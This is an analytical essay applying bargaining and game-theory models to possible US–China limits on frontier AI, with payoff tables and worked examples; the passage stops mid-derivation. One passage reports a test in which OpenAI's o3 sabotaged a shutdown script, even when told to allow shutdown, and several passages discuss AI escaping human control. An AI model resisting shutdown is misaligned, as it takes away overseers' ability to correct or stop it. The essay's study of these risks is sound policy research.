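# Bargaining over limits on AI capabilities during a race

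## The basic bargaining model and what an AI limit would cover

A capability limit is an agreed ceiling on the capabilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or an agreed halt to increasing them. It can also apply to the inputs that make systems more capable, such as computing power. The United States and China, where most frontier AI development happens, have no such agreement, and a limit would have little effect without both of them. The United States has the more capable systems. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) adopts an estimate of about seven months for the US lead. Researchers who model the race formally call the state in front the leader and its closest rival the follower.

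Stronger AI could bring both states economic growth and military advantage, and a state that stops alone gives its rival time to catch up. But the race is dangerous for both, because it could end in an accident, a war or AI systems that escape human control, so both could be better off if they slowed down together. Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how parties divide a gain they can get only by agreeing. Since the 1990s, political scientists have used it mostly to explain why states go to war even though war is so destructive. It also applies reasonably well to the AI race, because it shows what a deal would have to offer each side and where the deal is likely to break down.

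### What states could limit

The crudest limits apply to hardware. The blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China cap the electric power of the data centres they add. It argues that even a coarse cap would significantly delay the next stage of the race, in which AI systems improve their own successors, because that stage needs enormous amounts of new capacity.

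A more fine-grained limit would cap single training runs, the long computations that produce a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty based on this idea. It measures a run by its total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). The treaty would require approval and monitoring for any run above 10²² FLOP and ban any run above 10²⁴. This ceiling is strict enough that nobody could train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 today, since it took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To make the ceiling checkable, the treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

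AI capabilities can keep improving under a ceiling on computing power because, as Finke points out, better data and algorithms make models stronger at the same amount of computing power. Scher and colleagues therefore add a ban on research that advances frontier AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could check compliance with such a ban. Developers could still serve existing models to customers.

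States could also define the limit by capability, which is closer to what worries them than a FLOP count. The best-known recent example is Plan A, which AI Futures Project presents in the scenario *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. As Gan (2026) summarises it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts. Finke also cites a proposal never to build AI beyond certain levels. The weakness of all these schemes is that capabilities are hard to measure. Inspectors can count chips, but Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a particularly dangerous capability, so they set their thresholds low.

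Plan A is also a timed pause, because development restarts in 2040. Any of these limits can have an end date or a condition for loosening it. Finke reviewed the main arms and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. They mostly deal with members that want to leave early. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for safe development.

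Washington and Beijing have so far agreed to much less than this. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that after a summit in September 2026 they announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue for November. In November, according to the US Treasury Secretary, the two presidents agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, although VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. An incident channel is a confidence-building measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes such measures, which lower risk through transparency and cooperation, from agreed limits and reductions. The understanding on human involvement restricts how armies use AI but doesn't limit its capabilities.

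### Arms control between potential enemies

A capability limit would be arms control as the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined it in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They described its essential feature as the recognition of a common interest and of possible "cooperation even between potential enemies with respect to their military establishments". Jervis quotes the passage in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* and explains how odd it looked at the time. In the late 1950s, most people who cared about disarmament thought it would either have to wait for better relations between the superpowers or bring them about. Schelling and Halperin thought that two hostile states had reasons to cooperate on weapons while they were still hostile. Jervis adds, in terms close to the formal models of the 1990s, that even if only one side can win a war, both can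 end up worse off than they would have been under some other outcome.

The definition does not require the parties to trust each other, or even to have fewer weapons. Schelling's article *The Future of Arms Control*, from the same year, gives the aims as making war less likely, limiting it if it comes, and reducing the costs and risks of preparing for it. A capability limit serves the third aim most directly, since much of the danger in AI lies in the preparation.

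The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in one respect, because a warhead has no civilian use, while the same AI model can write business software and help plan an attack. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats this as the decisive barrier, arguing that a state cannot stop military AI without stopping economic AI, and that no state will sacrifice its own productivity that way. This seems too strong as a claim about every possible limit. The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts new frontier training and research but leaves today's applications running. Signing would still mean giving up some economic gains, though, and a model of the bargaining has to include that loss.

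### The bargaining range

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave the bargaining model of conflict its standard form. Two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1 that they can divide in any proportion. If they fail to agree, they fight. A takes everything with probability p and B takes everything with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, A loses c_A and B loses c_B from fighting. If both states are risk-neutral, fighting is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. These are their disagreement payoffs, which are what each expects to get without an agreement.

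A prefers any share above p − c_A to a fight. B prefers any share above 1 − p − c_B, so A's share must stay below p + c_B. Because both costs are positive, p − c_A is always lower than p + c_B, and both states prefer any division that gives A a share between these two values to fighting. This interval is the bargaining range. Its width, c_A + c_B, is the surplus, the total value that an agreement saves.

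Fearon gives the example of two parties who have $100 to split. Each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds, so fighting is worth $30 on average to each ($50 less the $20). Any split that gives each party more than $30 is therefore better for both than fighting. If the parties dislike risk, the range of such splits is wider, because they prefer a certain share to a gamble with the same average payoff.

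The puzzle is why two sides fight at all, since they could have agreed beforehand to whatever division the conflict produces and avoided its losses. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell compares this to an old paradox about strikes, in which workers and their employer both lose money before agreeing to a wage they could have settled on at the start. Fearon criticized earlier theories of war for giving reasons why fighting might look attractive without showing why the two sides failed to find something better. For the same reason, the leader's expectation of winning a race and the lack of a world government to stop it do not explain why the race happens.

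Fearon found two convincing answers. The first is private information. Each state knows things about its own strength or aims that the other does not, and has an incentive to misrepresent them, so the two may miss a deal that both would accept. The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both would prefer fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it and nobody could stop it from doing so. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to the period before one state builds superintelligence, and gives more weight to commitment problems.

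A third possible answer is that some prizes cannot be divided. Fearon thought this logically sound but rarely true of real disputes, since states can add money or other issues to a deal, or even draw lots. AI might look like an exception, because if the first state to reach superintelligence dominates all others for good, there is little to share. But Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that a bargaining range exists even when the prize cannot be divided. If the two states held a lottery with the same odds as the conflict, each would have the same chance of winning the prize, and neither would suffer the damage. But they have no way to make the loser respect the draw, so the indivisible prize is a commitment problem too.

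### A worked example

Powell's 2006 article has a slightly different version of the model that is handier for AI. Conflict destroys a fraction d of whatever is at stake, and the winner takes the rest. Let the stake be 100, standing for all the economic, military and political value that the two states could draw from advanced AI. Suppose that the leader would prevail with probability 0.6 and that conflict would destroy a fifth of the value, so d = 0.2. (The numbers are only for illustration.) The disagreement payoffs are then:

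- leader: 0.6 × (1 − 0.2) × 100 = 48
- follower: 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) × 100 = 32

Together the leader and the follower expect 80 from conflict, against 100 from a deal that destroys nothing, so the surplus is 20. The leader will not accept less than 48 and the follower will not accept less than 32, which leaves at most 68 for the leader. Any deal that gives the leader between 48 and 68 is better for both than conflict.

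In an AI agreement, the terms would determine each side's share. A freeze that preserved the leader's advantage might be worth 60 to the leader and 40 to the follower, in line with their odds in a conflict. The leader would then get 12 more than it can expect without a deal, and the follower 8 more. Equal ceilings on computing power would presumably favour the follower and might reduce the leader's share to 50, which is still within the range both sides would accept. The follower would reject terms worth 75 to the leader, because it would get only 25 and can expect 32 without a deal.

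When the leader is stronger, the range of deals that both sides prefer shifts in its favor but doesn't narrow. With a 0.9 chance of prevailing, the leader expects 72 and the follower 8, so both prefer any deal that gives the leader between 72 and 92, a range still 20 wide. A large lead is therefore a reason for the leader to demand better terms, but not by itself to refuse a deal.

Any AI benefits the two states give up under the limit, on the other hand, reduce the surplus by the same amount. If they gave up benefits worth 15, they would have 85 to divide, and the range would shrink to between 48 and 53. If they gave up 20, they would have nothing to gain by signing. This is probably the best way to state the worry about civilian uses: states have to lose less from a capability limit than from the conflict it prevents, which gets harder as frontier AI becomes more useful.

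### What "conflict" can stand for

In Fearon's model, states go to war if they fail to agree. If AI talks fail, the result could also be an unrestrained race, sanctions or sabotage, and the values of p and d depend on which outcome the two sides have in mind.

The race is the most natural reading. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) has a simple model in which two blocs either cooperate or race, and racing brings a significant risk of a catastrophe that severely harms both: malicious use of AI on a huge scale, a great-power war or loss of control over the systems. To "prevail" then means to win the race, and d can stand for the chance that the race leaves nothing for anybody. Gan's calibration uses a 75 percent probability of catastrophe under full-speed development. That figure comes from an AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan treats it as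 the upper end of a range, with 25 percent as the lower case. The table applies both figures to a leader with a 0.6 chance of prevailing, on the generous assumption that a deal would remove the risk entirely.

| Part of the stake that conflict destroys | Leader expects | Follower expects | Leader's share in deals that both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (for example, mild sanctions) | 57 | 38 | 57 to 62 |
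| 20% (the worked example) | 48 | 32 | 48 to 68 |
| 25% (Gan's lower case) | 45 | 30 | 45 to 70 |
| 75% (Gan's upper case) | 15 | 10 | 15 to 90 |

Sanctions, such as controls on chip exports, waste less than a dangerous race and so leave less room for a deal. Sabotage could waste much more if the victim retaliates. Preventive war is the most extreme option. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that a state which believes its rival is close to superintelligence may fear subjugation, and that great powers under such threats have sometimes attacked first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the same danger from the American side, examining how a United States with overwhelming AI could reassure the states it could overpower.

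A state's beliefs about the prize matter as much as the kind of conflict. Fearon notes that the costs in the model are relative to what the winner gains. For a war of given destructiveness, d is smaller for a government that expects AI to decide who dominates the century than for one that sees AI as one more useful industry. Talking up the prize can therefore narrow the bargaining range even when the damage from a war stays the same.

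All these calculations assume that the payoffs are fixed and the strengths are known, and neither is likely to be true in an AI race. States hide what their best systems can do, and an offer made without knowing the other side's strength runs some risk of refusal. Relative strength may also change after the signing, and Powell shows that a shift larger than the surplus can rule out every peaceful deal. The disagreement payoffs of 48 and 32 are themselves based on guesses about how a race would go.

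## What each side expects if talks fail: models of the race

Models of an AI race are meant to derive the disagreement payoffs, which the earlier example assumed, from the two states' choices. Most give each state two options, to race or to hold back, and compare the outcomes. The results depend mainly on what the winner gets, what the loser gets and how likely the race is to end in catastrophe.

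### Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 and losing it is worth 0. If both states hold back, each gets 50. A state that races alone is sure to win, but with probability q its AI causes a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing. If both race, each wins half the time and the risk is again q. The payoffs are then:

- both hold back: 50 each
- one races alone: 100 × (1 − q) for the racer, 0 for the other
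- both race: 50 × (1 − q) each

With q at 0.3, a state gets 70 from racing alone and 50 from joint restraint. If its rival races, it gets 35 by racing too and nothing by holding back. So each state races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 35 instead of 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Signing a deal would not help by itself, because either state could gain 20 by breaking it, which is the simplest form of a commitment problem.

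Once q passes one half, racing alone yields less than 50. At q = 0.6 it yields 40, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back would rather hold back too. But mutual racing is also stable, since a state whose rival races still gets 20 by racing and nothing by abstaining. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. The two states need confidence in each other. At q = 0.6, a state does better by holding back only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. At q = 0.9, a likelihood of one in nine is enough.

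In both games, the two sides together expect 100 × (1 − q) if they race and 100 if both hold back, so the surplus from a deal is 100q. A prisoner's dilemma therefore leaves plenty to bargain over, but the problem is getting both sides to comply after they sign. Gan's two risk figures, 25 and 75 percent, fall on opposite sides of the line between the two games.

The example assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, shows that this assumption can change which game the parties are playing. In his model, two parties each decide whether to let AI systems design their own successors. A party that does so gains a benefit of 1, whatever the other does, and causes expected damage of r to each party. Suppose the damage from two projects adds up. At r = 1/4, both parties are better off going ahead. At r = 3/4, they face a prisoner's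 dilemma. At r = 3/2, a project harms its own sponsor more than it helps, so neither party wants one even if the other has started. If two projects are only as dangerous as one, the r = 3/2 case becomes a stag hunt. Each party prefers to hold back if the other does, but if the other goes ahead, it faces the damage anyway and is better off gaining the benefit too. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these extremes.

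He compares the stag hunt to two tenants in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other gains nothing by abstaining, since the whole house would burn either way. He finds it odd that both would ever end up lighting candles, and suggests that they got into the habit with tiny candles and carried on when only large ones were for sale. On this account, states may race towards dangerous AI largely because everyone raced when AI was less dangerous.

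### What coming second is worth

In the worked example, losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe, so a state whose rival is racing never has a reason to stop. The table shows what happens if the loser instead gets 20 when there is no catastrophe, and joint restraint is still worth 50 to each state.

| Chance of catastrophe | Value of losing | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race (each) | Type of game |
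|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 70 | 0 | 35 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 0 | 40 | 0 | 20 | stag hunt |
| 10% | 20 | 90 | 18 | 54 | no surplus |
| 30% | 20 | 70 | 14 | 42 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 20 | 40 | 8 | 24 | stag hunt |

The line between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt stays at a risk of one half, but below a risk of one sixth, both states now do better in the race than under the limit, so neither has a reason to agree to it. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same feature. In each round, two players get 1 each if both develop safely and 2 each if both develop unsafely. Over the whole race, joint safety is worth more only if the maximum risk of ruin from unsafe play is above about 13 percent.

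At higher risks, a better payoff for second place has mixed effects. At q = 0.6, it shrinks the surplus from 60 to 52 because the expected outcome of a race is less bad. But a state that holds back also loses less if its rival cheats, so it needs only a 62 percent chance that the rival complies, instead of 67 percent. If losing were worth 50, it would need only a 50 percent chance.

A better outcome for the loser can also make the race itself safer. This result goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016 and the starting point for most later models. Each team in the model has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works safely with a probability equal to that team's safety level. Enmity measures how much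 a team minds losing. At enmity 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at enmity 0, it doesn't care who wins.

If two teams can each have any capability between 0 and 1, and each can see the other's, the model puts the probability of disaster at 67 percent at enmity 1 and 42 percent at enmity 0.5. If winning is worth 100, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises each team's average payoff from about 17 to 44, partly because second place is worth more and partly because the teams cut fewer corners. More competitors increase the risk, which reaches 83 percent with five teams at enmity 1. More surprisingly, information also increases the risk. If the two teams knew nobody's capability, including their own, the probability of disaster would fall to 50 percent at enmity 1 and to zero at enmity 0.5.

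Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects to reduce enmity. In their model, however, teams cannot agree to stop, and a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a hated rival. The model is better at explaining why racers neglect safety than when they would agree to a limit.

Scholars disagree about how bad losing the race would be. Fearon, whose bargaining model opened this subject, addresses the question in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a system that can match people at most important tasks. Fearon doubts that AGI could reliably destroy a rival's nuclear forces or defend perfectly against them, since nobody could test such an operation realistically and the defender could use decoys or other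 delivery systems. If he is right, even a far richer state could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one, so second place would still be worth a good deal. Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that expects to lose its deterrent will behave as if second place were worth nothing, whether or not Fearon is right.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the consequences of that belief. A state deploys AGI at a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader and follower divide a prize. Otherwise both suffer a loss D. This loss does not affect a state's choice between leading and following, because the state would suffer it in either role. Suppose that π is 0.8, I is 10, D is 300 and the follower gets nothing. A state then prefers leading to following when the prize exceeds 12.5, but deployment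 has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds 87.5. Tan calls the gap between these values the "suicide region". A larger D widens the gap because it raises only the upper value. In this example, the gap closes only when the follower's share of the prize reaches about 46 percent.

Beliefs about safety can make this worse. A state that thinks its engineers are more careful than its rival's has another reason to go first, and that reason gets stronger as D increases. If D is 300, a ten-percentage-point difference in the expected chance of success adds 30 to the value of leading.

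The cancellation holds only if the rival will deploy anyway, and Tan says that the model starts with the race already under way. But an agreement would change what the rival does. In the same example, the two states would together avoid an expected loss of 120 if neither deployed. So the risk of catastrophe doesn't affect either state's decision, but avoiding it makes up a large part of the surplus from an agreement. This is a reason to negotiate before either side is ready to deploy.

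### What a state gains by speeding up

The country that loses a race may still get something of value. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline programme and a faster one that neglects risk. The country that reaches AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c.

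Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a stag hunt, which the report calls a coordination game. With A at 100, B at 0 and x at 0.2, a country gains 30 by accelerating alone, so both are tempted whenever c is below 30. Raising B to 60 cuts the gain to 12. Unlike in the worked example, a better second place makes cooperation easier and has no drawback, because somebody still builds AGI under the baseline programme. The two countries still get A and B between them, and they lose nothing by going slowly. The surplus is 2c, however small c is. A capability limit that delayed or gave up the benefits of AI would be harder to agree on.

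Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. With probability p nobody reaches it in a given round, and both collect interim returns from their less advanced AI. Write C for what each gets when both stay at baseline and F for what a country gets by accelerating alone. For countries that fix their pace at the start, joint restraint is stable if

(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

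With the earlier numbers and c at 10, the bracket equals 20. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, baseline development has to yield only about 2.2 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to yield 20 more. The incentive to defect is therefore harder to outweigh as AGI gets closer. Countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently after any violation. When AGI is far enough off, this threat sustains restraint if interim returns are higher when both go slowly than when both race. The threat relies on the shadow of the future, the weight that states give to their later dealings, which shrinks as the end of the race approaches.

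The report acknowledges its simplifications. It assumes that both countries have the same payoffs and know them, that a second accelerating country adds no further risk, and that the chance of reaching AGI is the same in every round. In reality, the United States and China differ in strength, and the last assumption looks especially doubtful because progress in AI speeds up further progress.

A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), is more pessimistic about what happens without a deal. It also starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. "Wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs and the option of a pre-emptive strike make the rivalry worse. Repeated play also makes it worse, whereas in Abraham and colleagues' model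 it can help. The results need not conflict, since repetition helps in the earlier model only while moderation yields high payoffs along the way. In Root's model, cooperation becomes possible once he adds the cumulative risks of misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation. If he is right that the alternative to a deal is sabotage, both states should expect less from failed talks than a model of pure racing suggests, and the surplus from a deal is larger.

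### When restraint serves a state's own interest

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues for restraint by claiming that the usual argument for racing defeats itself. It accepts two assumptions behind that argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and care above all about survival. It argues that a race under these assumptions endangers even the winner. A rival that expects to be defenceless may attack before the project is finished. If it doesn't, the AI may escape control. An advantage is likely to be decisive only if capabilities increase very quickly, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. Losing control of a system that can defeat armies would be about as bad as losing a war. Finally, the few people who command such a system could dominate their own country, so an American victory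 might end American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude from this that states face a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. Their payoff table gives each side 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. As printed, it also gives 2 to a state that cooperates alone and 0 to its rival, which would make cooperation always best, but their text makes clear that they meant the reverse. With that correction, the payoffs equal those of the worked example at q = 0.9, divided by five. This explains why they think imperfect verification could be enough. At that level of danger, a state needs only a one-in-nine chance that its rival will comply for cooperation to be worthwhile. Someone who puts the danger at 60 percent would want much more reassurance, and below 50 percent the trust dilemma disappears.

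They also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States is 90 percent sure that it can control a superintelligence, and sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, racing carries a 10 percent risk of the worst outcome and restraint carries a 20 percent risk. By the same arithmetic, a treaty that brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent would make restraint the better choice.

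The argument is strongest for the risks of war and loss of control, which threaten both states. The danger to democracy is a weaker deterrent, because leaders who expect to command the system may not see gaining power as a loss, and the Chinese government has no liberal democracy to protect.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to work out how bad a catastrophe must be before self-interest favours a moratorium. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and the harm from losing control of a superintelligence at C, which can be much greater than 1. A state that loses a safe race gets 1 − W, so W = 1 means the winner takes everything. Racing improves a state's odds against a rival that pauses, but carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins. They base that figure on surveys of AI researchers. The variable σ represents technological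 uncertainty. When σ is small, a slight advantage in capability or speed almost decides the race.

Each state has two thresholds for C. Above the lower one it will pause if its rival pauses, and above the higher one it will pause even if its rival races. Their formulas give these values for two equally capable states:

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
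| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Smaller prize for winning (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

In the first row, two states will race if they think losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, which the paper calls the world of Trust. Above 8.9 each would pause even if the other did not. If C stands for human extinction, a government could easily put the ratio above 1.6, and one that takes the possibility seriously could put it above 8.9.

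A lead makes the leader more willing to pause than the follower. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice (with W = 1 and σ = 0.1). It would then join a mutual pause at any positive C, because it expects to win anyway, and would pause alone if C were above about 1.4. The follower would not pause, even if the leader did, until C reached about 3.6. Between those two values, the leader holds back and the follower races to catch up, which the paper calls Subversion. A confident leader could therefore be willing to hold back but struggle to get its rival to do the same, at least if the two agree on how bad a catastrophe would be.

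"Pausing" is milder than it sounds in this model, because a state that pauses can still win, and if both states pause, there is still a winner and no catastrophe. As in the RAND model, delay itself causes no loss, so the thresholds are probably too low for a treaty that halts development.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures; a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe; and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. This is decent evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show whether any government thinks losing control is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues also concede that competition still dominates.

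### The objection that the United States has nothing to gain

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject any bargain. They expect China to sign a treaty and cheat, while American courts and companies would mostly obey it, and they cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They also argue that slowing everyone down would help China catch up, because it is behind in frontier models and in the hardware to run them. They consider verification nearly impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. Their alternative is to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China and its partners chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and talent. They cite estimates that the West's control over these inputs could last five to ten years.

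R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* reaches a similar but milder conclusion. The think tank favours talks on shared concerns and crisis channels, but warns that enforceable limits on American companies would let other countries catch up with or overtake them.

The charge that China would cheat implies that signing would give the United States the payoff from holding back alone, not the payoff from joint restraint. If cheating is certain, the United States should refuse in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. If it is only likely, the answer depends on how dangerous the race is. Suppose that the United States would win a mutual race 80 percent of the time, and that a limit that protects its lead is worth 70 to it if China complies and nothing if China cheats. With a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 56 to the United States, and it should sign only if it is at least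 80 percent confident that China will comply. With a 60 percent risk, racing is worth 32 and the required confidence falls to 46 percent.

China's weaker position, like any gap between the two sides, mainly affects the terms of a deal. At a 30 percent risk, China expects only 14 from the race, so any limit worth between 56 and 86 to the United States would leave both better off. This shared gain would disappear only if the race were nearly safe, or if each government cared only about its position relative to the other. In the second case, every gain for one side would be a loss for the other, and there would be nothing to negotiate. Dodge and Hochberg come close to this view when they write that China will join only if it expects a comparative advantage.

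A shared catastrophe is the exception, and their treatment of it is the weakest part of their case. They report a test by the research group Palisade in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. They conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is incredibly important. Yet when they recommend going as fast as possible, they don't account for the harm from an American system that escapes control. American policy has shown a similar gap. They quote Vice President Vance telling the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

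Before the September 2026 talks, the Center for American Progress argued that loss of control, the omitted risk, threatens both countries and gives them something to discuss despite their distrust, although it did not expect a treaty. This shows that a surplus may exist, but it doesn't answer the charge that China would cheat. Katzke and Futerman answer that charge in part. They argue that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and that inspectors could tell it apart from ordinary civilian AI more easily than Dodge and Hochberg suppose.

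Other replies question how well the United States would do without an agreement. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that aggressive American restrictions could provoke a conflict with China and wreck progress towards a common safety framework. If so, a strategy of denial worsens what the United States can expect if talks fail. Dodge and Hochberg also describe how the controls are being evaded. Singapore has charged three men over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities have sought access to restricted American chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg see this as a reason for stricter enforcement, but it is also a reason to doubt that denial would preserve the American lead for ten years, and therefore to put a lower value on racing.

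## Dividing the gains: holding out, patience and payments to the follower

Negotiators can choose among many limits, which the two sides will usually rank differently, whereas a prisoner's dilemma has only one cooperative outcome, in which both sides hold back. The worked example, in which a race is worth 48 to the leader and 32 to the follower, included a freeze at current levels and equal ceilings on computing power. A third option is a ceiling at the follower's level, which would force the leader to withdraw its best systems. Suppose this is worth 45 to the leader and 55 to the follower.

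| Limit | Leader gets | Follower gets | Leader's gain over a race | Follower's gain over a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at current levels | 60 | 40 | 12 | 8 |
| Equal ceilings on computing power | 50 | 50 | 2 | 18 |
| Ceiling at the follower's level | 45 | 55 | −3 | 23 |

Both states would do better under the freeze, the equal ceilings or any compromise between them than in the race. But the leader prefers the freeze, while the follower prefers equal ceilings and would like a ceiling at its own level even more. The leader would refuse that ceiling unless the follower added a concession worth at least 3.

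Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that scholars who treat arms control as a prisoner's dilemma skip the first step, in which states bargain over the terms of an agreement they might later break. He also thinks that no game with two options per side can represent this bargaining well, because it takes time and each side can bluff about the least it would accept.

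Gan's model of an AI pause, in which two governments face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to pause or advance, includes a little bargaining. The leader proposes how intensively to monitor a pause, and the follower can only accept or refuse. Being able to make one final offer is a great advantage. If the leader could make such an offer on the limit itself, it could demand terms worth almost 68, since the follower would still get slightly more than the 32 it expects from a race. In real talks, the follower can make a counteroffer.

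### The solutions of Nash and Rubinstein

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much two rational parties should expect to gain from a negotiation if they are equally skilled and know each other's preferences. He set out conditions that a reasonable answer should meet. The parties don't settle for one deal if another would make both better off. If their situations are identical, they gain equally. Their choice doesn't change if they lose options they would not have chosen, or if either side measures its payoffs on a different scale. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over no agreement.

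In the worked example, if a deal is worth x to the leader, the leader gains x − 48 and the follower gains 68 − x. The product of these gains reaches its maximum of 100 at x = 58, where the leader gets 58, the follower gets 42 and each side gains 10. The freeze comes close with a product of 96, while equal ceilings yield only 36. Nash allows the parties to draw lots, and an 80 percent chance of the freeze with a 20 percent chance of equal ceilings would give them exactly 58 and 42 on average. Real governments would more likely sign a freeze with slightly looser terms for the follower.

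An equal split of the surplus still rewards a strong position, because each side first keeps its disagreement payoff. It also rewards a state for making its rival's position worse. Suppose the leader imposes sanctions that lower its own payoff by 2 and the follower's by 6 for as long as there is no deal. The race is then worth 46 to the leader and 26 to the follower, and Nash's rule gives the leader 60 instead of 58. A leader may therefore want to tighten chip controls before talks, even if the controls hurt its own companies.

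*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces Nash's condition about lost options with a different one, and the resulting rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Suppose the leader cannot get anything better than the freeze, so its gain is at most 12, while the follower could still gain up to 20. Nash's rule still gives the leader 58, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives it 55.5. Neither rule is obviously right for governments, so 58 is more a plausible midpoint than a forecast.

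Nash's solution also leaves out the negotiation. The economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled it in 1982 as a series of alternating offers. One side proposes a division of the surplus, and the other accepts or makes a counteroffer in the next round. A gain is worth less the later it comes, so both sides lose by delaying. If a gain comes one round later, the leader gets a fraction δ_L of its value and the follower gets a fraction δ_F. A more patient state has a higher δ.

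Let x be the fraction of the surplus that the leader keeps when it makes the offer, and y the fraction that the follower keeps when it does. The follower accepts any offer that is as good as waiting a round to make its own, so the leader offers it exactly that much: 1 − x = δ_F y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = δ_L x. Together these give

x = (1 − δ_F) / (1 − δ_L δ_F).

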